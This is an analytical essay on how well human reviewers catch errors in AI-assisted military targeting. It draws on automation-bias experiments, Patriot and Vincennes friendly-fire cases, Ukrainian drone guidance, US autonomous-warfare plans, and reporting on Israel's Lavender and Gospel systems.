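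Making reviewers more suspicious won't correct automation bias unless they can also tell wrong proposals from right ones. An officer who refuses half of all proposals at random will catch half the wrong ones but also reject half the right ones.

The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues found in 1993 that people who monitored an automated system while doing other tasks missed many more of its failures than people who only monitored it. Experience with a good system can also make people careless. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

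When software improves, wrong strikes may therefore fall by less than software errors do. In an invented example, software is wrong in 5 of 100 proposals and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, so one wrong strike gets through. An upgrade cuts the errors to 1 in 100, but the reviewers relax and catch only 20 per cent, so an average of 0.8 wrong strikes get through. Wrong strikes fall by only a fifth even though software errors fall by four-fifths.

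### Friendly and enemy aircraft

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), had about 9,000 participants in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants were taught to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each one, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

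In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Switching also varied with participants' confidence in their own ability. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores.

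Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice. Those rounds gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

A high switching rate isn't necessarily bad, because half the advice was right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing on average by taking such advice. The switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse, are better evidence. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, the share of these switches that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This supports teaching operators about AI, although people who already know about AI may differ in other ways from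 those an army trains.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

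When the AI advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. They think military training may explain it but acknowledge they cannot prove this. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the public had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

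The cadets' catch rate was probably a little worse than 8.3 per cent suggests. The number of rounds in the analysis implies that it includes rounds in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer, so the cadet had no right answer to give up. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice, they abandoned about 11 per cent of their right answers when the AI contradicted them (8.3 ÷ 0.77). The share of errors that review catches, c, would still be high. But the cadets, unlike the officer in the fast headquarters, had already formed their own view and could check the advice against the evidence.

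Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of all the rounds they counted, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because only about half the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject nine in ten correct recommendations. It probably includes rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer, so no change was needed. The researchers call their measure narrow and say that it cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

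The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser was "extensively tested" and in 4.6 per cent when told it was not. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment advice with either label was equally likely to be wrong. An army that fields a hastily tested model therefore needs to tell its officers so, because they may adjust their trust accordingly.

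### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference. Its participants, 135 students in a laboratory and 423 adults online, played the operator of an armed drone. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the destruction caused by a drone strike.

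In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for 0.65 seconds. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, and it disagreed with them at random in half the rounds.

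| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants were more likely to keep their first answer if they had been confident in it or had identified the people as civilians. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed, and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. People might therefore defer about as much to military software without a face or a voice.

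Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task differs greatly from real targeting. The photographs contained no evidence that participants could go back and check, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. They were unsure of their memories, and the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Given those beliefs, it was reasonable to change their answers. If the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time, a student who always deferred to it would have raised their accuracy from 72 to 90 per cent.

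The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people will follow a useless machine when they cannot tell it is useless. An operator who knew how often the robot was wrong would have had good reason to ignore it, but someone has to measure that error rate first.

### Israeli personnel who trusted software less

Two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel, published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, gave a different result. The participants used a close replica of an AI system that supports real targeting. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or reluctance to rely on the software, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the software's recommendations reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful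 evaluation.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky conducted with two colleagues. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information eliminated this difference. He found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

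These results count against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But the experiments compared approval of proposals from software and from people, and did not measure whether participants caught errors. Suppose officers approve 70 of 100 proposals from analysts and 60 of 100 from software. They trust the software less, yet all of the software's wrong proposals could be among the 60 they approved. Similarly, an explanation that raises approval helps only if it raises approval of right proposals more than of wrong ones.

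The kind of decision may explain some of the difference between the Israeli results and those of Holbrook and colleagues. People may accept that a machine sees or remembers better than they do but doubt that it can weigh lives. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant said they had followed the robot blindly, though people who defer to a machine may not realise or admit it.

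If this explanation is right, an officer might spend a long time challenging the software's judgment on whether a militant's death justifies the risk to his neighbours, but accept without question that the man in the photograph is the militant. Her distrust of the software would then not help her catch a mistaken identity.

Laboratory studies also leave out many of the conditions that might wear a reviewer down. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on their survey, whereas the officer in the fast headquarters reviews files all day under pressure to approve them. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could instruct troops to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. Horowitz and Kahn mention that established practice favoured the automatic settings in two fatal Patriot missile accidents in 2003.

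### Why most of the flags can be wrong

A reviewer's job also depends on how rare real targets are. Suppose software searches records on 10,000 people, of whom 200 are lawful targets. It flags 90 per cent of the targets and 5 per cent of everyone else:

- correct flags: 200 × 0.90 = 180
- wrong flags: 9,800 × 0.05 = 490

The software has classified 94.9 per cent of the people correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as about 95 per cent accurate. Yet 73 per cent of the people it flags are not lawful targets, because other people outnumber targets 49 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the targets do. An officer who takes the advertised accuracy to mean that 95 of every 100 flagged people are lawful targets will be badly misled.

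If review catches 30 per cent of the wrong flags, 343 people who are not lawful targets remain on the list. If it catches 90 per cent, 49 remain. In both cases, reviewers don't find the 20 targets that the software missed, because nobody opens their files.

The main drawback of better review is the time it takes. One Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target in Gaza (Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*), though Kahn and colleagues doubt that decisions there took only seconds. At 20 seconds per file, 670 reviews take under four hours. At 15 minutes per file, they take about 168 hours, or more than eight days for a headquarters with twenty staff-hours a day.

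If the quick review catches 30 per cent of the errors and the slow one 90 per cent, the slow review takes 164 more hours and removes another 294 wrongly listed people, which is about 33 minutes of staff work per person. These catch rates are invented, and an extra quarter of an hour helps only if the officer has something independent to check, such as a second source or a recent photograph. But an army that cuts review time is making a similar trade between staff hours and errors, and it could measure how many more errors it accepts for each hour saved.

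Better software can also save review time. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other people instead of 5 per cent, it would produce 98 wrong flags before any review, instead of 490. Reviewers of the original software would have to catch 80 per cent of its wrong flags to get down to 98.

### What might make review better

One remedy is for the software to show how uncertain it is, so that an officer can spend more of her 15 minutes on the doubtful files. The stated probabilities must be accurate, meaning that about 70 of every 100 people marked "70 per cent" are lawful targets. Users must also take notice of them. The cadets responded to information about testing, but the young members of the public in the comparison group hardly did. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among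 people who know little about AI.

Militaries could also require officers to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before any advice, or advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals, but they did not test either idea on decisions to kill. Their participants, like Horowitz and Kahn's, gave an initial answer before receiving advice, and most of Holbrook's still reversed it when the robot disagreed. A first judgement therefore offers limited protection if the same person can drop it. It would be more useful if a second officer had to examine every case in which the first changed her mind.

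There is also a practical difficulty. If officers receive only the files of people the software has flagged, they know its classification before they read a file. To prevent this, the headquarters would have to mix in files on people the software had not flagged. Adding one for each flagged person would double the work, though it might also turn up some of the 20 missed targets.

Seeding known errors means adding files with known mistakes to the queue. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. If a headquarters planted 60 wrong files and its officers approved 42, it would know that they were catching about 30 per cent, give or take 12 percentage points. It could then use a measured value for c, the share of errors caught, instead of a guess. Seeding might also keep officers alert, since people seem to check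 less when a machine is always right. The planted files must never lead to a real strike, and they show only how well officers catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

The most direct remedy is to limit how many files the software sends for review. With twenty staff-hours a day and 15 minutes per file, the headquarters can review 80 files a day. It can cap the software's output at that number or have it send only the strongest cases. Some targets will then escape, which may be unacceptable if one is a mobile missile launcher. A limit makes more sense for a target that will still be there next week. The headquarters could also suspend the limit when it is under attack.

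Shereshevsky gives a reason to limit the number of strikes even if human review were perfect. An AI system might find fifty lawful targets a day where people once found a hundred a year, and an army that attacked them all could cause far more destruction without breaking the law. One of his proposals is that, when software helped find a target, a strike that puts civilians at risk should be allowed only if the target is of high value. Officers would then have fewer files to approve, but they would need to agree on what makes a target valuable.

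### People alone also make mistakes

Defenders of AI targeting can object that this evidence compares the machine with perfection. People working without the software also misread photographs, trust bad informants and get tired. The fair comparison is between the whole system, including the software, the reviewers and the time they have, and the same staff working without the software.

Suppose analysts examine all 10,000 records themselves for 15 minutes each, find half the lawful targets, and wrongly list 2 per cent of everyone else. These rates are invented too.

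| System | Lawful targets listed | Other people listed | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 100 | 196 | 2,500 hours |
| Software with 20-second review | 180 | 343 | 4 hours |
| Software with 15-minute review | 180 | 49 | 168 hours |

On these numbers, the software with careful review is better than the analysts in every respect, and refusing to use it would lead to more civilian deaths. The software with quick review is harder to judge. It lists slightly fewer wrong people for each lawful target than the analysts do (1.9 against 2.0), so its defenders could call it more precise. But it wrongly lists 147 more people in total than the analysts do, and it produces its list in an afternoon.

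The table is calculated as if reviewers never reject a correct flag. If algorithm aversion led them to reject a quarter of the correct flags, the list would lose 45 lawful targets, some of whom might go on to kill soldiers or civilians. If the software were very accurate, reviewers could even do more harm than good by overruling it when it was right.

Armed forces could test whether human review catches machine errors by giving the same past cases, with known answers, to analysts alone, to software alone and to the two together, and recording false positives, false negatives and the time taken. The trial would need to run at the pace the headquarters intends to keep in war, because a catch rate measured at 15 minutes per file is a poor guide to what the same officers would catch in 20 seconds.

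## The record of weapons that select or track targets themselves

For decades, air defence crews have worked with software that can fire without them, so combat has already tested how people and machines work together at speed. Phalanx guns, Aegis warships, Patriot batteries and Harpy-type loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) can select and engage targets under defined conditions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). There is more public evidence on Patriot than on the others. This American missile system killed three friendly airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and prompted several investigations.

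### Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its computer classifies each object the radar tracks, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators see these classifications as icons. The battery can also send an aircraft a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically.

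In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high risk of error was acceptable there because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace, where friend and foe are easier to confuse.

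John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. Early studies he took part in found the software too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because people could not act fast enough to take part in every step of a ballistic missile engagement. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft. He warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, but over the following years the Army reduced crews' training and experience.

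### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives this sequence:

1. The Tornado's flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world and not on those Iraq was known to have.
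2. The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
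5. They fired and killed both airmen. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). By the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so a person made the final decision. But they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their only independent evidence, the aircraft's silence, seemed to confirm the mistake.

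Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it, but nobody was hurt. By then, commanders had moved their launchers to standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode, because they wanted a second check before anything fired.

About a week after that, electromagnetic interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the radar. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. As the interceptor neared the false missile's expected position, its own seeker searched for a target and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

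Investigators blamed operators at two batteries, according to a Washington Post report by Thomas Ricks that the AI Incident Database reprints. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because it judged that he could have aborted the missile in flight and that there was evidence for doing so. But he would have had to recognise that evidence while the missile was flying, in a unit that taught people not to doubt the system. Hawley thought the blame was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

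### A tiny error rate and two wrong shots in eleven

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and two in which Patriot shot down friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the eleven engagements were mistakes.

Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 flights. As in the earlier example of flagged people, real targets were so rare that even a tiny error rate made a large share of the results wrong. With nine real missiles, keeping wrong shots below one in a hundred would have required Patriot to shoot down fewer than one aircraft in about 450,000 flights.

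The board blamed three main weaknesses. IFF worked very badly, the air defence systems shared too little information, and Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control. It was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed IFF, which had already performed poorly in many exercises.

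Giving operators more control is not a certain remedy. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air. Monitoring is hard even for skilled operators. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

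Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system, and argues that one with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automatic. The Army has since added oversight and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

### The Vincennes crew and the missing number

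On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. Kahn and colleagues make the broader claim that the system had identified the aircraft as civilian.

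Congress and the Navy pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which a crew that expects an attack unconsciously misreads information that doesn't fit that expectation. Later researchers instead blamed too much information and awkward displays. The Aegis display showed an aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, told Ding that he had pushed in the 1970s for an indicator showing the rate of climb or descent. His managers replied, with some reason, that screen space was limited and that operators already had too much to read.

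Jaffe's memories are less reliable than evidence from before the accident, because they are nearly 50 years old and events proved Jaffe right. Government auditors who did their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988 found that Aegis crews could often guess the direction, timing and type of the threats in their tests. A harder test might have shown how easily a crew under stress misread the altitude.

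The case supports giving people clearer information, but it doesn't show that Aegis should have made the decision alone. Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude, but a climbing aircraft can also be hostile, so nobody knows whether the system would have held fire.

### When people are too slow

The Army sent Patriot to stop ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board rated eight of Patriot's nine engagements with them as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. This record is impressive but short, since a system that succeeded 72 per cent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of nine successes in a row. The Iraqi missiles were also fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds fired in 1991, did not break up in flight.

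Despite his criticism, Hawley favours near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. He also warns against operators who trust the machine too little and interfere with it. Public combat records for the faster gun defences on ships are much sparser than Patriot's, so the case for them rests mainly on flight times, such as the 36 seconds in the earlier missile example.

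After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask for permission. Hawley thought the decision took Patriot out of the war, and that it was only by luck that Iraq didn't fire more missiles at the areas Patriot was protecting. He reported that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. Because of two accidents, the Army had therefore lost some of the speed it had accepted the automatic mode to gain, which fits Horowitz's idea of "adoption backsliding".

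Delay in fixing a software error has also led to deaths. In the last days of the 1991 war, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The battery's software had a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran without a restart. Ding notes that specialists knew about the error and had already written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for that long.

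Advocates of speed can fairly cite this case as support for one kind of speed, the quick repair of known faults. The Army was similarly slow to fix IFF and to act on Hawley's warning. Ding argues more broadly that software causes fewer accidents when its users work with developers from the start, and he cites planning software that the Air Force revised repeatedly and used during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. This supports Hegseth's wish for constant feedback from users, though learning from mistakes is less dangerous when planning evacuation flights than in an air battle.

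### Why jamming favours guidance on board

In Ukraine, the pressure to automate comes from broken radio links as well as short reaction times. Most small drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that carry the video and the pilot's commands. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, writes in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 15 seconds to cross 300 metres, so its pilot can lose the video and controls for the last 15 seconds before impact.

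Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones. Even a working link may lag by two or three seconds. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has left.

Developers have responded with "last-mile" guidance. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, Bondar describes a small add-on module, sometimes just a camera and a chip. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and locks on to it. The software then follows the target's image and steers the drone into the target without needing the radio link. One Ukrainian company's module costs $50 to $100.

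Both armies have also flown drones that a pilot controls through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. But War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reported that countermeasures were already in development and that AI targeting was the next phase.

### What the hit rates measure

In March 2025, Breaking Defense reported Bondar's findings with the claim that AI had raised drones' chances of hitting Russian targets "three- or four-fold". The figures behind such claims come from very different people.

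| Figure | What it describes | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% success | Most missions with small, cheap FPV drones | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| 30–50% success | The same missions with highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| 10–20% rising to 70–80% | Successful engagements without and with autonomous navigation | CSIS's summary, which names no unit, trial or company |
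| Eight or nine drones per target falling to one or two | Drones needed to achieve an objective | CSIS's summary |
| Over 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 | The semi-autonomous Bumblebee drone | The manufacturer's pamphlet |

The row on drones per target may restate the success-rate estimate rather than add separate evidence. If each drone succeeds with probability p, one success takes 1/p drones on average, which is five to ten at the lower success rates and fewer than one and a half at the higher ones.

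The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent is 1.4 to 2.7 times the 30 to 50 per cent that skilled pilots achieve. Guidance therefore helps beginners most, which matters to an army short of people. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

Nobody has published a trial that sent similar drones against similar targets with and without guidance. Units may save the better drones for easier or more valuable targets, which would bias the comparison either way. "Success" may also mean only that the drone struck within a "reasonable radius", since the software can guide a drone to a tank without hitting its weak point. A large gain is still plausible, because onboard guidance solves a problem that clearly causes many failures.

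The newer accounts add few measurements. An article reposted online as *Ukranian Drones* describes a Bumblebee drone hitting a building that piloted drones had missed. It exploded against an outer wall, and it was unclear whether it harmed the Russian soldiers there. Bumblebees have made 1,000 flights, which shows that they are in regular use but not how often they hit their targets.

None of these figures shows how often drones hit the wrong target. A strike that destroyed a civilian van would count as a success if the pilot mistook the van for a military vehicle and reported a success. Guided drones were also still rare in 2024, when 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought had AI features.

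### Following a target and choosing one

A drone that follows a truck its pilot has picked out resembles a homing missile, which Directive 3000.09 treats as semi-autonomous. Bondar found that people in Ukraine still made the decision to engage. She told Nover that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Even Ukraine's first attack without infantry, near Kharkiv in December 2024, used ground robots and drones that people steered remotely.

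Even when a pilot chooses the target, a drone that follows it on its own can leave the pilot unable to call off the strike. A drone that locks on from one kilometre away and flies at 20 metres a second takes 50 seconds to arrive. In that time, soldiers might surrender or an ambulance might pull up beside the target. The pilot could steer the drone away if the link still worked, but not if it had been jammed.

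Going from following a target to choosing one may be a small step, because much of it is software on the same module. A company called The Fourth Law is testing automatic target recognition and hopes that pilots will eventually just launch a drone and mark a point on a map. CSIS also describes a ZIR System product that can be sent to find and destroy targets within a set zone without any communication. The types it can identify range from tanks and artillery to infantry, minivans and civilian cars. A pilot may benefit from seeing all of these marked on a screen, but a drone that chose its own targets would need to be limited to far fewer types.

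Software that selects targets would also have to resist deception. Both armies set out inflatable tanks and false guns. Developers say their software can recognize some decoys that fool people, but they have to keep retraining it as the enemy changes its methods, so software that was reliable in one month's tests may not be reliable the next.

### The scale of American plans

The US government wants to adopt such weapons on a much larger scale. Hegseth set up Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and to win "the cost exchange", according to Vincent. Winning that exchange means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone costs. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

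The command does not exist yet. Trump can create it under existing law, but the Senate must confirm a four-star commander, and the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, as National Law Review explains. Project Agincourt's leaders have written that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has. A Senate bill would set up a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. That authority could help if the testers are free to delay a weapon their commander wants to field.

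In October, Hegseth said that each armed service would set up its own component of the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Army's acting secretary has already ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, supply boats and "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. "Fires" usually means artillery and missiles, so the phrase could describe a launcher that drives and reloads itself while people choose its targets, or one that also chooses the targets. Patriot's history suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

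Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum applies the same urgency to defence. In the corrected version of 5 November 2026, Vincent found, Hegseth tells officials to log any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction". Anyone who waits 30 days without an answer must notify Hegseth's office. Such a log could have exposed the slow correction of the software that failed at Dhahran. To compare the risk of inaction with the risk of acting, Hegseth would also need a log of friendly or civilian aircraft that these weapons hit or nearly hit. The Patriot's near misses in 1991 remained anecdotal, and the Army kept trusting the system.

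According to ExecutiveGov, officials must also reuse test results and clearances from other services when a commander faces the same threat. This saves time and will often be safe. But Patriot's automatic mode also came from a missile defence system that others had built, and its designers gave too little thought to the different surroundings. A small drone poses the same threat over a remote outpost as beside a busy airport, but a missed identification would have very different consequences.

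### Conditions that made automatic fire tolerable

Patriot's successes and failures can be compared unusually directly, because the same kind of battery stopped nine missiles and shot down two aircraft within a few weeks. Limiting the system to a narrow class of targets helped only when the software's criteria for that class were narrow too. The settings for anti-radiation missiles, a seemingly specific category, were broad enough that a descending jet matched them. British investigators wanted criteria based on the weapons Iraq had, which would have protected the Tornado without slowing the crew.

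The F/A-18 case shows a different weakness. The radar showed a missile that wasn't there, and no criteria can help much with that kind of error, though a second sensor might have helped. Other sensors observed most of the nine real missile engagements, but the Defense Science Board found that air defence systems did not share and compare their tracks well enough for a battery to rely on them in combat.

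Confining a weapon to a bounded area is safer when friendly forces and civilians stay out of that area. The Tornado followed its published route home, but the route's planners had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Limiting how long a weapon can fire by itself also leaves fewer chances for a mistake, which was why the launchers were put on standby. This safeguard failed because a single order both prepared the launchers and released them to fire. Separate controls for the two steps would have given the officer the chance he thought he had to check the target again before firing.

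Someone could have stopped each of the fatal shots. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited, and the officer could have aborted the missile that hit the F/A-18. But they had no reason to doubt what their screens showed, or too little time to find one. A Ukrainian pilot may have a clear reason to stop a drone but no link to do it with. To use their ability to stop a weapon well, operators need time, a working link and information that doesn't come from the weapon itself.

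The harm a mistake could do also matters. The Fourth Law imagines small sentry drones beside a trench that would launch themselves at incoming FPV drones. They would attack only one kind of machine, close to the trench, for a few seconds, and their usual mistake would be to destroy a cheap drone from their own side. Ukraine already loses some control of its own drones to friendly jamming. The American "autonomous fires" would be much harder to justify if they chose their own targets, because a long-range missile can land where no one has checked who else is there.

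## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In 2003 a Patriot crew had to judge a single radar track, but in the wars in Gaza and Iran, intelligence staffs have used software to list thousands of people and buildings, which commanders then attacked with ordinary bombs and missiles. This decision-support software affects what analysts look at and how many targets a small staff can process in a day.

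### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is a tool for finding buildings and other physical targets. The Israeli military says it first used Gospel in an operation in 2021 (IDF, 2024, last updated 19 October 2026). It also says Gospel combines separate data sets and suggests objects that may have links to an armed group, and an analyst then investigates them. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, reported in 2023 that Gospel produced targets "almost automatically". The Conversation repeats a former intelligence officer's description of Gospel as "a mass assassination factory".

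Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told +972 that Lavender, a tool for identifying targets, scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 according to how many characteristics of a militant they matched (Abraham, 2024). The data behind the scores included some civil defence workers (Fortune, 2024), so Lavender may have treated signs of rescue work as signs of militancy. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted the military when someone on Lavender's list went home, often to his family.

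Early in the war, the Israeli army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt lists from the Lavender software without checking why it had marked each person, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* reports that the officers estimated about one marking in ten was an error. The officers also said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, according to Sumability's *Israel's AI-powered targeting system under scrutiny over civilian deaths in Gaza*, a summary of press reports. The Israeli military calls the central claims "completely false".

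| Question | The officers' account | The Israeli military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that scores people and marks likely militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| How many people did it mark? | As many as 37,000 at one point | No figure |
| How often is it wrong? | About 10 per cent of the time | No figure, but the tools reduce errors |
| Who reviews the result? | An officer, for about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target is male | An analyst, then an intelligence officer, then a commander |
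| How much civilian harm may a strike cause? | Up to 20 deaths for a junior militant | No fixed number; commanders assess each strike separately |

The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said. In its denial, the military mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be true if an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each approved a target in seconds. The military has not published how long its reviews took or how many proposals its staff rejected.

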